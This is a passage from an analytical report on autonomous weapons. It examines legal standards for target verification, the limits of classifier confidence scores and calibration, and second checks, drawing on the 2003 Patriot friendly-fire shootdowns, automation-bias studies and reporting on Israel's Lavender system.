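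Sari wanted the expert group to state that paragraph 12A permits delegation. More generally, he preferred to leave human judgement and control undefined if states couldn't agree on the details, because he thought a poor definition would be worse than none. The drawback is that one army could let its weapons make legal assessments while another prohibited this, and both could claim to follow the same text.

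### Can a person judge every match in advance?

The ICRC could reply to Sari that if users limit the area, time and type of target narrowly enough, they can judge before launch that anything matching the profile will be lawful to attack. The users would then have made the whole legal determination, and the weapon would only detect which object matches the profile and where it is.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint project of the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes when a machine might carry out part of the verification. Users may reasonably assume that every match will be a military objective if the target profile is meant to cover only objects such as warships or incoming missiles, and the nature of those objects will not change while the weapon is active. The assumption would not hold for a bridge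 unless people also controlled its surroundings in real time. Boulanin and colleagues treat the attack as starting at activation because, from then on, the weapon directly endangers anything in its area that fits the profile, even before detecting it.

Wood, who studies the ethics of war at Hamburg University of Technology, also holds that the legal judgement is made in the decision to deploy. He argues that a weapon is not an agent and can't carry out an "attack" in the legal sense. After launch, it only executes a process, as a guided missile does. But he would allow far more uses than the ICRC would.

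Wood imagines an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians among the staff. A bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill the soldiers. It would probably also kill three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle. He argues that if the bomb would be lawful, the drone would be too, and that the attacker would have to choose the drone because it would kill fewer civilians.

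This treats the building as the target and the mistaken shootings as incidental harm. On Sari's premise, each person the drone selects is a separate target that requires verification. An army that knows its drone will shoot cleaners therefore has a verification problem, which it can't solve only by counting the deaths in its proportionality assessment. The Milošević judgment supports Sari's view here, because the judges considered the people attacked as well as the character of the place.

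The ICRC's reply works well for a radar at sea. Suppose a navy sends a weapon like Harpy over open ocean for forty minutes. The weapon's library contains only the radar that guides missiles from one class of enemy frigate. Before launch, an officer checks that no neutral navy with the same radar is operating nearby and that no merchant ships are close enough to be hit. She can then reasonably believe that any match will be a lawful target. Wood notes that no one could reasonably mistake a warship for a civilian ship.

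Some risk remains, because a frigate might surrender by lowering its flag, which the weapon can't detect. If the crew also switched off the radar, the weapon would break off its attack. Sari would say that the weapon completes the verification when it picks out a ship, while the ICRC could call this a technical step. The difference has little effect on what the navy may do.

The reply is much weaker for a lorry in a town. Suppose an army sends a weapon with a camera to find lorries carrying ammunition. From above, they look the same as lorries carrying flour. Reducing the search from an hour to five minutes leaves less time for the situation to change, but the officer still doesn't know what is inside a lorry she has never seen. Restricting the profile to a model of lorry that only the army uses would help, but such a lorry could still be taking wounded soldiers to hospital or standing beside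 a queue outside a bakery.

The officer could narrow the search until the only possible match was a lorry she had just watched soldiers load with shells. But then she would have determined the specific target herself, so the exclusion in the June text would apply. In a town, limits strict enough to make her advance judgement reliable may leave the weapon with no real choice of target.

Sari's approach would not easily justify this attack either. If the weapon can send pictures to an operator who can verify the lorry more reliably, the duty to do everything feasible will normally require the operator to take part. If the enemy has jammed the link, the weapon has to reach the required certainty alone, and a picture of a closed lorry is poor evidence of its load.

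The two approaches would lead to different results if the weapon had better evidence, for example if its sensors had recorded soldiers loading the lorry at an ammunition depot and then tracked it continuously into the town. Sari could accept this as verification if the system had proved reliable enough, although someone or something would still have to assess the danger to people nearby. The ICRC would not accept it, because no person would have judged whether that lorry was a lawful target.

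## What a system's confidence score can and cannot show

Sari would let a weapon finish verifying a target if it can reach the certainty that the law requires. In practice, the weapon compares a confidence score with a threshold that people set before launch. The threshold protects civilians only if matches that pass it are nearly always correct, and users can't tell from the score alone whether they are.

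### How a recognition model produces a score

A recognition model learns categories from labelled images. For each new image, it calculates a raw number for every category, and a higher number means a better fit. These numbers can take any value, so the model converts them into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), a study of image classifiers, describes a common method called softmax, which exponentiates each raw number and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentiated numbers.

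Suppose a model can classify a vehicle only as a launcher, a lorry or a tractor. For one vehicle, it calculates values of 3 for launcher, 1 for lorry and 0 for tractor. Exponentiating these gives about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 23.8. The score for launcher is 20.1 divided by 23.8, or 0.84. The calculation does not guarantee that 84% of vehicles with this score will be launchers, even though the score looks like a probability.

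### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its scores agree with how often it is right. For example, nine in ten of the matches that a calibrated model scores at 0.9 are correct under the tested conditions. Developers check this with images whose contents they know. They group the model's answers by score and compare each group's average score with its share of correct answers. If a group's average is 0.9 but only 70% of its answers are correct, the model is overconfident.

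Developers can often correct such errors. In an example from *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, a model determined whether an image contained a vehicle, but its scores were too close to 0 and 1. A formula fitted to its past answers made the scores less extreme. This correction, called recalibration, does not change the model's ability to recognise vehicles.

A well-calibrated model can still be bad at telling targets apart. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, point out that a model can be calibrated even if it gives every input the same score, as long as that score equals the overall frequency. If one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, a model that scores every vehicle at 0.01 is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding launchers.

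### What a threshold does

In another invented example, one vehicle in 100 in an area is a rocket launcher. At the chosen threshold, a recognition system detects 95% of launchers and wrongly flags 2% of other vehicles. Only about 32% of the vehicles it flags are launchers.

Suppose the system scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. It flags 95 of the launchers and 2% of the other 9,900 vehicles, or 198. Only 95 of the 293 flagged vehicles, or 32.4%, are therefore launchers.

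If half the vehicles are launchers, the same system flags 4,750 of the 5,000 launchers and 100 of the 5,000 other vehicles, so about 98% of flagged vehicles are launchers. The error rates are the same as before, and only the proportion of launchers in the traffic has changed.

Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the system miss more launchers. Suppose a higher threshold lowers the detection rate to 80% and the rate of false matches to 0.2%. If one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, four in five flagged vehicles would now be launchers, but the system would miss 20 of every 100 launchers instead of 5.

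| Per 10,000 vehicles (invented figures) | Launchers flagged | Launchers missed | Other vehicles flagged | Share of flagged vehicles that are launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 is a launcher, original threshold | 95 | 5 | 198 | 32% |
| 1 in 100 is a launcher, higher threshold | 80 | 20 | about 20 | 80% |
| Half are launchers, original threshold | 4,750 | 250 | 100 | 98% |

The choice between these thresholds depends on how the user weighs missing a launcher against striking something else. A commander whose troops are under rocket fire may want the lower threshold, while the people driving the other vehicles would want the higher one.

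The meaning of a score also depends on the mix of traffic. If developers calibrated the system on images half of which showed launchers, a score of 0.9 meant odds of nine to one that the vehicle was a launcher. On a road with one launcher for every 99 other vehicles, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%, but the display still shows 0.9. A user who knew the real mix could correct the score, but armies rarely know how many launchers an enemy has hidden in an area.

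Long searches add to the risk. If errors on different vehicles are independent, a system that wrongly flags 2% of ordinary vehicles has about an even chance of flagging at least one of the first 35 it examines. This partly supports the ICRC's proposed limits on time and area, since a weapon that searches longer or more widely will usually meet more civilian vehicles.

Human observers have the same problem. A soldier who recognised 95% of launchers and mistook 2% of other vehicles for them would also be right in only about 32% of the cases where they reported a launcher. But the soldier may be able to wait, ask a colleague or look for a crew. A second check could improve the system's result too, if it tended to make different mistakes.

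### Clouds, noise and blur

So far, the example has assumed that error rates in the field are the same as in the tests. Lehmann and colleagues used clean images to train a simple classifier on top of each of 16 image models, and tested them on four collections of satellite and aerial scenes. To simulate worse conditions, they then added cloud and shadow, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity.

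On the clean images, the models were right 84% of the time on average, and their confidence differed from their accuracy by only about four percentage points. Their average accuracy fell sharply as the images got worse:

| Type of corruption | Accuracy at level 3 | Accuracy at level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and shadow | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 15% | 8% |
| Motion blur | 66% | 47% |

Poor recognition is expected at level 5, which represents complete cloud cover. The more serious finding for a weapon's threshold is that confidence fell less than accuracy. At level 3, the gap between them was more than 20 percentage points for all but one of the models. At level 5, it ranged from 32 to 82 points. Almost all the models were overconfident, and the problem was worst where they made the most mistakes.

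Sari argues that a weapon applies the legal presumption of civilian status when it holds fire because a match falls below the threshold. This works only if the score falls when the evidence gets worse. Lehmann and colleagues also tested whether models could avoid mistakes by setting aside their least confident answers, perhaps for a person to examine. They concluded that this cannot screen out confident wrong answers. A weapon with the same fault would strike in some of the cases where the threshold should have stopped it.

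The usual remedies, such as temperature scaling and averaging five classifiers, did not counteract the deterioration. Temperature scaling divides all the raw numbers by a single factor to make the scores more or less extreme. The researchers chose the factor using 400 clean images, as a developer without images of the later bad conditions would. Another type of classifier roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. Ovadia and colleagues had already found that temperature scaling often fails when conditions change even moderately.

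The models' calibration ranking on clean images was almost unrelated to their ranking under level 3 cloud, so an army could not have avoided the problem by choosing the model that was best calibrated on clean images. Using models originally trained on satellite or aerial images did not help either. In one analysis, about 14% of the test images were both strongly affected by the corruption and wrongly classified by these models with confidence above 0.9, compared with about 6% for models trained on everyday photographs.

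The experiment shows that good calibration in clear weather is weak evidence about calibration in bad weather. It doesn't give error rates for any weapon, because the images showed whole scenes, not individual vehicles, and the corruption was simulated. A military developer could also train a model on cloudy images.

Research on road scenes found a different pattern of errors. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a study in which Oksuz and colleagues trained a detector on one collection of driving images and tested it on another. At the chosen threshold, its errors were mostly missed objects. In a second study, Kuzucu and colleagues recalibrated a detector for foggy street scenes. This improved the confidence scores, but the detector still located objects less accurately than in clear weather. Both studies set their thresholds once, using images like those in the training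 data, so neither could guarantee a particular miss rate in the new conditions.

The difference may arise partly because the satellite models had to assign every image to a category, whereas a detector can miss an object entirely. For civilians, a weapon that misses objects in fog is safer than one that misidentifies them with high confidence. However, an army whose weapons keep missing launchers may lower the confidence threshold, and more of the vehicles they hit will then not be launchers.

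Newer methods may reduce the problem. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tested systems that locate objects in three dimensions in road scenes, using several kinds of corrupted input at three levels of severity. Standard recalibration did little better than no recalibration. Methods that also took account of how densely the training data covered similar inputs did better, including on a system calibrated in Boston and tested in Singapore, but they don't guarantee reliable scores in every new place.

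*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors used outside their original conditions, explains why confidence scores are hard to correct. Developers need correctly labelled images from the new conditions to know how often the model is wrong there, and a force entering a new area may have very few. Calibration errors can also differ between kinds of object and between regions, so a correction that works for tanks may not work for lorries.

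### Decoys and unfamiliar objects

Enemies use decoys to fool sensors. A good decoy has the features in the target profile, so a high score may only show that the enemy has copied them well. The 2% rate of false flags in the example applies to ordinary vehicles. If the enemy puts out dozens of inflatable launchers, that rate could be far higher.

Striking a decoy may waste a munition without killing anyone, but it is more serious if the enemy has placed the decoy near a house. The enemy can also disguise real launchers as civilian lorries. If the army then widens its target profile to include such lorries, it puts real civilian lorries at greater risk.

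Public tests of decoys and of infrared seekers are hard to find. Lehmann and colleagues reviewed 152 papers on models for satellite and aerial images, and none reported a measure of calibration. Only one of the models they discuss, HyperSIGMA, came with a test against adversarial attacks, which are changes to an image designed to cause a wrong answer. Armed forces may have better results that they keep secret, but outsiders can't rely on them.

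Objects that were missing from the training data cause a related problem. The three-category model described earlier has no category for a combine harvester, but its scores for launcher, lorry and tractor must still add up to 1. If the harvester's long unloading pipe resembles a launch tube more than anything on a lorry or tractor, the score for launcher could be high. Developers can add a test for unfamiliar inputs, but the test may also fail.

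Radar works through cloud, but it does not remove this difficulty. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of target recognition in radar images, lists recognising unfamiliar inputs as a goal for future research. It also calls for models that warn when a target is new or there is too much noise, instead of forcing an answer.

Data on military vehicles are also scarcer than data on landscapes. MSTAR, a standard collection of radar images of military vehicles, contains 3,671 images, whereas one of the satellite collections in Lehmann's study had 24,800 for training alone. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared calibration methods on MSTAR, using between 10% and 100% of the training images. It says that changes between training and testing are especially hard to handle when training data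 are limited. An army may have only a few usable images of a new enemy vehicle.

### A match does not establish lawfulness

Even a perfectly calibrated score applies only to the category the model has learned. A score of 0.99 for "lorry" may mean that the object is almost certainly a lorry, but it doesn't show whether the lorry is carrying ammunition or flour.

Users therefore have to consider both the probability that the system has identified an object correctly and the probability that such an object is a lawful target. In another invented example, 90% of flagged objects are lorries of a certain model, and the army is using 40% of those lorries for military purposes. If the other 10% of flagged objects are all civilian, only 36% of flagged objects are lawful targets. Better recognition could raise that to 40% at most, because identifying a lorry's model doesn't show what people are using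 it for.

A reliable score for "tank" covers most of what attackers need to know about the target itself. Wood argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that in a war between regular armies, distinguishing lawful targets from unlawful ones is often a simple matter of recognising objects. Attackers may usually strike an enemy tank or fighter jet, subject to the rules that protect civilians nearby.

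Wood accepts that an anti-tank weapon may strike heavy construction vehicles that fit its profile. He thinks such failures will be fairly predictable if the weapon is reliable, so the commander can take them into account. That is reasonable if developers have tested the weapon against construction vehicles and the commander knows whether any are in the area. Without that testing, the system could give a construction vehicle a high score for "tank", and the commander would have no sign of the mistake from the score.

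Wood also disputes the claim that weapons can't respect surrender because they can't read intentions. The law protects soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender, and he says machines can reliably recognise patterns such as laying down weapons and raising hands. A model may do this well in good light at close range, but a high score for "enemy uniform" doesn't show whether the person is surrendering. The weapon needs a separate test for that, with its own rate of misses.

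Military procedures can also obscure this distinction. Sari cites the researcher Merel Ekelhof, who observes that forces may establish positive identification from a single intelligence source that does not show whether the object is a lawful target. In such cases, completing the procedure is not enough to satisfy the law.

### The rule on doubt

Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, attackers who are in doubt about whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) sets a similar rule for objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If attackers are in doubt whether such an object is contributing effectively to military action, they must presume that it is not.

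Article 52(3) concerns doubt about how people are using an object. A camera system may classify a building as a school with a score of 0.99, but the score does not show whether soldiers are firing from the roof. A high score can even be a reason to hold fire, because it confirms that the building is of a kind covered by the article's presumption of civilian use.

Neither article specifies how much doubt is enough. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol says that attackers must seek more information if they have even slight doubt. According to Sari, lawyers widely reject this as unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete. Britain's military manual gives the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is "substantial". The United States requires a good-faith belief that the target is lawful, and rules out attacks based on "mere speculation". Its manual says that being a man of military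 age is not sufficient reason to attack someone.

Norway's test requires that a target be more likely than not to be lawful. In the first case of the invented example, the flagged vehicles would fail this test because only 32% of them are launchers. With the higher threshold, 80% are launchers, so they would pass if nothing else cast doubt on the targets. It is much less clear whether 80% amounts to the "reasonable certainty" that France and Spain require, since one strike in five would hit something that was not a launcher.

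NATO's standard for positive identification is also "reasonable certainty". The standard covers an object's function as well as its location, so a score based on appearance meets only part of it. Sari also cites several lawyers who regard standards of positive identification as policies for applying the law, not as evidence of a threshold that the law requires. An army could therefore set a stricter threshold than the law demands.

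Courts have also avoided percentages. Israel's Supreme Court has required well-based information before an army treats a civilian as taking a direct part in hostilities, and has described the army's burden of proof as heavy. The Yugoslavia tribunal tried Pavle Strugar, a Yugoslav People's Army general, over the 1991 shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town in Croatia. The defence could not rely on the mere possibility that enemy forces were there. The judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none.

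### Could a percentage express the legal standard?

The argument for making armies state the share of wrong strikes they expect is that it would show what level of error they accept. Two armies can both claim reasonable certainty even if one accepts one wrong strike in 50 and the other accepts one in five. With a stated figure, their governments and courts could compare them, and a commander would know what the developers meant by "reliable".

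Many lawyers doubt that a fixed percentage could work. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, say that abstract discussions tend to treat the required certainty as a particular threshold. They argue, as does Sari, that the level should vary with the military advantage of the attack and the danger if attackers have misidentified the target. An object racing towards a ship may justify a quick decision on limited evidence, whereas a parked lorry that threatens nobody usually allows time for another look, and the people around it may die if the attacker is wrong.

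On this view, a threshold fixed before launch can become too low during a long search. Users might set it for a supply route outside a town, based on the traffic they expect. An hour later, the ammunition lorries may matter less to the battle and the road may be full of families leaving. An attack would then require more certainty, but the threshold would be the same. Programmers could make it vary with the surroundings, but the weapon would then have to assess military advantage and danger to civilians, which Sari says current systems cannot do adequately.

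A confidence score also leaves out evidence that nobody has measured. An officer may know that a farmer keeps a water tanker at a certain crossroads, when the model's tests included no water tankers. She can take the tanker into account even if she cannot say how many points it should take off the score.

These are good reasons not to treat any score as sufficient, but weaker reasons to ignore measured error rates, which can show that an attack should not go ahead. If tests in similar traffic show that two in three flagged vehicles are not launchers, an officer who knows this would struggle to justify a strike based on a flag alone under any of the national standards described here.

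Wood explains that the law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they acted. What officers know can therefore also affect how courts judge them. An officer who sees only "launcher: 0.95" may honestly believe that she is almost certain to be right. Her belief would be harder to defend if the army had given her the error rates and the expected traffic. An army that has this information but gives officers only the score makes mistakes more likely and those officers harder to hold responsible.

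### What states have said about scores

Governments appear to have said little in the expert group about how high a confidence score should be or what it should mean. The United States said in its 2019 paper that internal procedures for review and testing are essential to implementing humanitarian law, which supports measuring a system's errors but does not set a threshold. A CCW GGE (2019) working paper addressed the technical problem more directly, warning that machine learning, including in image recognition, brings a risk of inherent unpredictability and makes results hard to explain. It said that limits on a weapon's task, time and area might only partly reduce the unpredictability caused by the weapon's surroundings.

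While arguing over the word "identify", the group also discussed what a match establishes. A definition proposed in September 2025 described identification as scanning the surroundings for potential targets and matching a person or object against a stored profile. A confidence score measures how well a system does this. But Sari reports that a background paper by the Chair also used "identification" for deciding whether something is a lawful military target. When "identify" returned to the text, some delegations welcomed it because they thought it brought the text closer to the rule of distinction, which concerns lawfulness.

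The Chair left the proposed definition of identification out of the December 2025 and June 2026 texts, so neither specifies whether "identifying" a target means matching it to a profile or finding that it is lawful to attack.

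## Whether a second check must be separate from the targeting system

A recognition system can be highly confident and still wrong, so an obvious precaution is to have someone or something else check the target before the weapon strikes. A check is separate if it can stop the attack and does not depend on the sensors, data or model that proposed the target. An operator who confirms a target from the system's own display can stop the attack but has no new evidence. An analyst watching the target through another drone has new evidence, but it is useless if she can't stop the attack in time.

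### Five kinds of check

A person with other evidence can catch the widest range of mistakes. Suppose a weapon classifies a vehicle on its camera as a rocket launcher. An officer who can call a nearby patrol may learn that the vehicle is a combine harvester, or a real launcher standing outside a crowded clinic. She can respond to facts that nobody thought to include in the target profile. However, her evidence may be less separate than it looks. If an informant's tip sent the weapon to that road and she relies on the same informant, a false tip will mislead both. She also usually knows the system's conclusion before she starts looking.

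A second sensor of a different kind can reveal mistakes caused by the first sensor's limits. A heat sensor may show that an inflatable launcher has no warm engine, though the enemy can put a heater in the decoy. Radar works through cloud that blocks a camera's view. But two sensors on one munition rely on the same estimate of where the munition is and which vehicle it is following, so both may examine the wrong lorry. None of these sensors shows what a closed lorry is carrying.

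In identification friend or foe (IFF), a ground station or aircraft sends a coded signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. An answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence may only mean that the transponder is broken, so it matters a great deal how a force responds to silence. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, which concerns an incident in March 2026, a former pilot explained that a pilot who gets no friendly identification goes on to a visual check rather than firing. It was unclear whether the F-15s had their transponders on. All six crew members ejected safely.

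An independently built model can catch errors that are specific to the first one. For example, if most of the first model's pictures of launchers showed desert, it may have learned to associate launchers with sand, and a model trained on other pictures might not repeat the mistake. But both models still depend on the same camera, so fog or a good decoy can fool them both. They may also have learned from the same few collections of military images. In the experiment by Lehmann and colleagues, nearly all of the 16 image models became overconfident under simulated bad conditions. This is a reason not to assume that a second model will be right when the first is wrong, although it doesn't show that the models misclassified the same images.

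When a weapon checks a no-strike database, it compares the target's coordinates with a list of hospitals, schools and other protected places. The check doesn't depend on what the target looks like, so it can protect a hospital that resembles a barracks from the air. But the list won't include an ambulance on the road or a clinic that opened last week in a warehouse. The check also fails if the weapon has the wrong position, perhaps because the enemy is sending it false navigation signals. An army would be misusing the list if it treated a building's absence from it as evidence that the building was military.

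A rule-based component can forbid a strike that breaks legal or operational conditions. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, describe a hypothetical targeting system that combines a learned model with explicit legal tests. Its proportionality test divides the expected civilian harm by the military advantage and rejects the attack if the result exceeds a set limit. The system can also refuse to be used if the weapon is indiscriminate, causes unnecessary suffering or breaches a treaty. It repeats the tests until the moment of the strike, in case the circumstances have changed. They aim to show that a programmer could set out such a system, and make no claim about whether anyone could build each part.

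A component that can only forbid attacks has an advantage over a second model because it can never cause a strike that the rest of the system has not proposed. People can also read its rules. But Kwik and colleagues note that their legal tests draw on the same inputs. Suppose the rule forbids any attack in which the harm is more than half the advantage, on some agreed scale. If the recognition model identifies a launcher worth 10, with expected harm of 2, the ratio is 0.2 and the rule allows the attack. If the vehicle is really a bus with twenty passengers, the rule still receives 10 and 2 and allows the attack. The rule would be a more separate check if it used other information, such as the positions of hospitals in the database.

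### How much a second check improves the result

In the earlier invented example, a system flagged 95 of 100 launchers and 198 of 9,900 other vehicles, so about 32% of the flagged vehicles were launchers. Suppose a second check has the same error rates, and a strike is allowed only if both the system and the check flag the vehicle.

If the second check's errors are independent of the first's, it confirms on average 95% of the 95 launchers (95 × 0.95 = 90.25) and 2% of the 198 other vehicles (198 × 0.02 = 3.96). About 96% of the vehicles flagged by both checks are therefore launchers (90.25 of 94.21). But the share of launchers missed rises from 5% with the first check alone to 9.75% with both.

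It is a strong assumption that the two checks make errors independently. Both might misclassify lorries with long covered loads as launchers, for example, so that the second check repeats half of the first one's false alarms. If the second check still misses launchers independently of the first, 90.25 launchers and 99 other vehicles remain, so about 48% of the remaining vehicles are launchers. If the second check repeats every result of the first, 95 launchers and 198 other vehicles remain, the same as after the first check alone.

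| Per 10,000 vehicles, 100 of them launchers (invented figures) | Launchers flagged | Launchers missed | Other vehicles flagged | Share of flagged vehicles that are launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 95 | 5 | 198 | 32% |
| Second check with independent errors | about 90 | about 10 | about 4 | 96% |
| Second check repeats half the false alarms | about 90 | about 10 | 99 | 48% |
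| Second check repeats every result | 95 | 5 | 198 | 32% |

Tested alone, all three second checks would look identical, with 95% detection and 2% false alarms. Developers can tell them apart only by running each one on the same vehicles as the first check and counting the mistakes the two share. Even a small overlap lowers the share of flagged vehicles that are launchers. For that share to be 90%, the second check could repeat only about 10 of the first check's 198 false alarms, or one in twenty.

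A poor second check may also protect bystanders less than raising the threshold of the first. In the earlier example, the higher threshold left 80 launchers and about 20 other vehicles open to attack. The second check that repeats half the false alarms misses fewer launchers, but leaves about five times as many other vehicles open to attack.

The effect of a second check also depends on how an army combines the results. If it allowed a strike whenever either of two independent checks flagged a vehicle as a launcher, it would miss almost no launchers, but it would also allow strikes on about 392 other vehicles, and only about 20% of its targets would be launchers. A second check protects people only if a disagreement between the checks stops the attack or sends it for further review.

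### The Tornado shootdown

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. Patriot is an air-defence system whose radar and computer detect and classify objects. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, while in semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise the shot.

Coalition flights far outnumbered Iraqi missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The two shootdowns of friendly aircraft were only about one for every 20,000 sorties, but they made up two of the Patriots' eleven engagements, or nearly one in five.

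The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired and killed the pilot and navigator.

Several checks could have prevented this, according to the British board of inquiry in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The first was the classification itself. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The board thought the army should have based the criteria on the threat from Iraq.

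IFF should then have identified the aircraft as friendly. The Tornado did not answer the battery's encrypted signal, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The board thought poor communications might have made the code harder to obtain.

The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had covered generic threats more than false alarms.

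These checks overlapped because the Patriot's criteria for a hostile missile included the lack of an IFF response. The broken transponder therefore removed a safeguard and also helped the aircraft fit the hostile profile. When the crew saw that the aircraft had not answered, the computer had already counted the missing response against it.

The board concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. In this case, a later check with the same radar could have been more useful than immediate confirmation by a person.

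In the American inquiry, US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed the transponder as only one of eight contributory factors. Its list is more useful for designing a check, because some transponders will always fail and the rest of the system must still work when they do.

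The army also knew about the weakness. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports on an army briefing, which said that too small a share of aircraft had been positively identified in past exercises and tests in the region. The briefing recommended operating the batteries manually and avoiding units that fire on their own. The Defense Science Board likewise said that the encrypted IFF system's poor performance in the war was no surprise after many training exercises.

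### The F/A-18 shootdown

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders added a second check. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), they left the system in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Hawley is an army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led a study of the shootdowns. On 2 April, under this arrangement, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

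Published accounts differ over how this happened. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes a summary of Central Command's findings. According to that summary, one battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which marked the aircraft's path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake. Operators at all three posts became "increasingly confident" that they were seeing one hostile missile. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

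In Hawley's account, nobody ordered a launch. Electromagnetic interference with the Patriot's radar had caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at the battalion's command post told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He only meant them to prepare, but they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

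The accounts point to different faults in the second check. If Central Command was right, the posts treated their agreement as corroboration even though the two batteries used the same type of system and the operators knew of each other's reports. The second battery had its own radar and crew but still repeated the error. If Hawley was right, the second check failed because one command both prepared the launchers and removed the last obstacle to firing. In that case, permission to attack should have required a separate decision that nobody could make by accident.

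Reforms after the war addressed some of these problems. The Defense Science Board had found that sensors such as those on Patriot batteries, warships and surveillance aircraft could not reliably match their tracks of the same object. It called for better links between them, more control by operators, and safe corridors for returning aircraft. In *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004), the U.S. Army announced satellite radios for battalion command posts and software to improve the identification and matching of tracks. Hawley reports that trainees now learn to question the system's classifications, but that similar incidents still occurred in later tests, especially when events departed from the script.

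### People who approve what a machine proposes

The Patriot crews showed signs of automation bias. Hawley argues that long periods of successful operation make this worse, because operators stop making checks that seem unnecessary. Operators are also poor at watching for rare failures over many hours. In his experience, the requirement for "positive human control" over such systems could mean little more than having someone sit at the controls.

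In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured the effect directly by asking 80 students to monitor gauges during a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually reliable but failed to report a few events and sometimes gave wrong advice. On the events the aid missed, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it in about 65% of cases, even though accurate gauges in front of them showed otherwise.

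The participants were students, not trained soldiers, and no lives depended on their answers. But the finding matters for the design of a second check, because the students had separate evidence and many did not use it. Giving an officer a second drone feed may help little if she sees the system's identification first and has ten seconds to agree. The army could ask her to record what she thinks the object is before it shows her the system's identification.

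Experience with AI may also matter. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A short training course could therefore make some officers worse at checking a system.

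The best-known allegations of cursory approval in war concern Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly identified suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because people approved the strikes. In an April 2024 investigation by Yuval Abraham for *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers said that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war in Gaza. According to some of them, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The army reportedly knew from a sample that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong.

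The Israeli military disputed this account. It said that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether a person is one, and that information systems are only tools for analysts. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that the target meets the legal definitions and the military's additional restrictions.

If the officers' description is accurate, the approval was a very weak check. Confirming that a target is male can reveal that the system has confused a man with a woman, but not that it has mistaken a male civilian for a fighter. If all of the wrongly identified people were men, the error rate after approval would still be 10%. If analysts followed the directives as the military describes them, and used evidence beyond what had led the system to mark the person, they were making a separate check. Both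 accounts can be partly true, since officers under pressure may not have followed the written rules.

### What governments have asked for

Governments in the UN expert group have mostly discussed second checks as a matter of human involvement. The 2025 papers listed by Reaching Critical Will include one on the "human element" from eleven European states, including France, Germany and the Netherlands. In March 2026, according to the UN transcript, the disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu told the group that human judgement and control must be retained "in every use of force". A person can have this kind of control while seeing only the system's own data.

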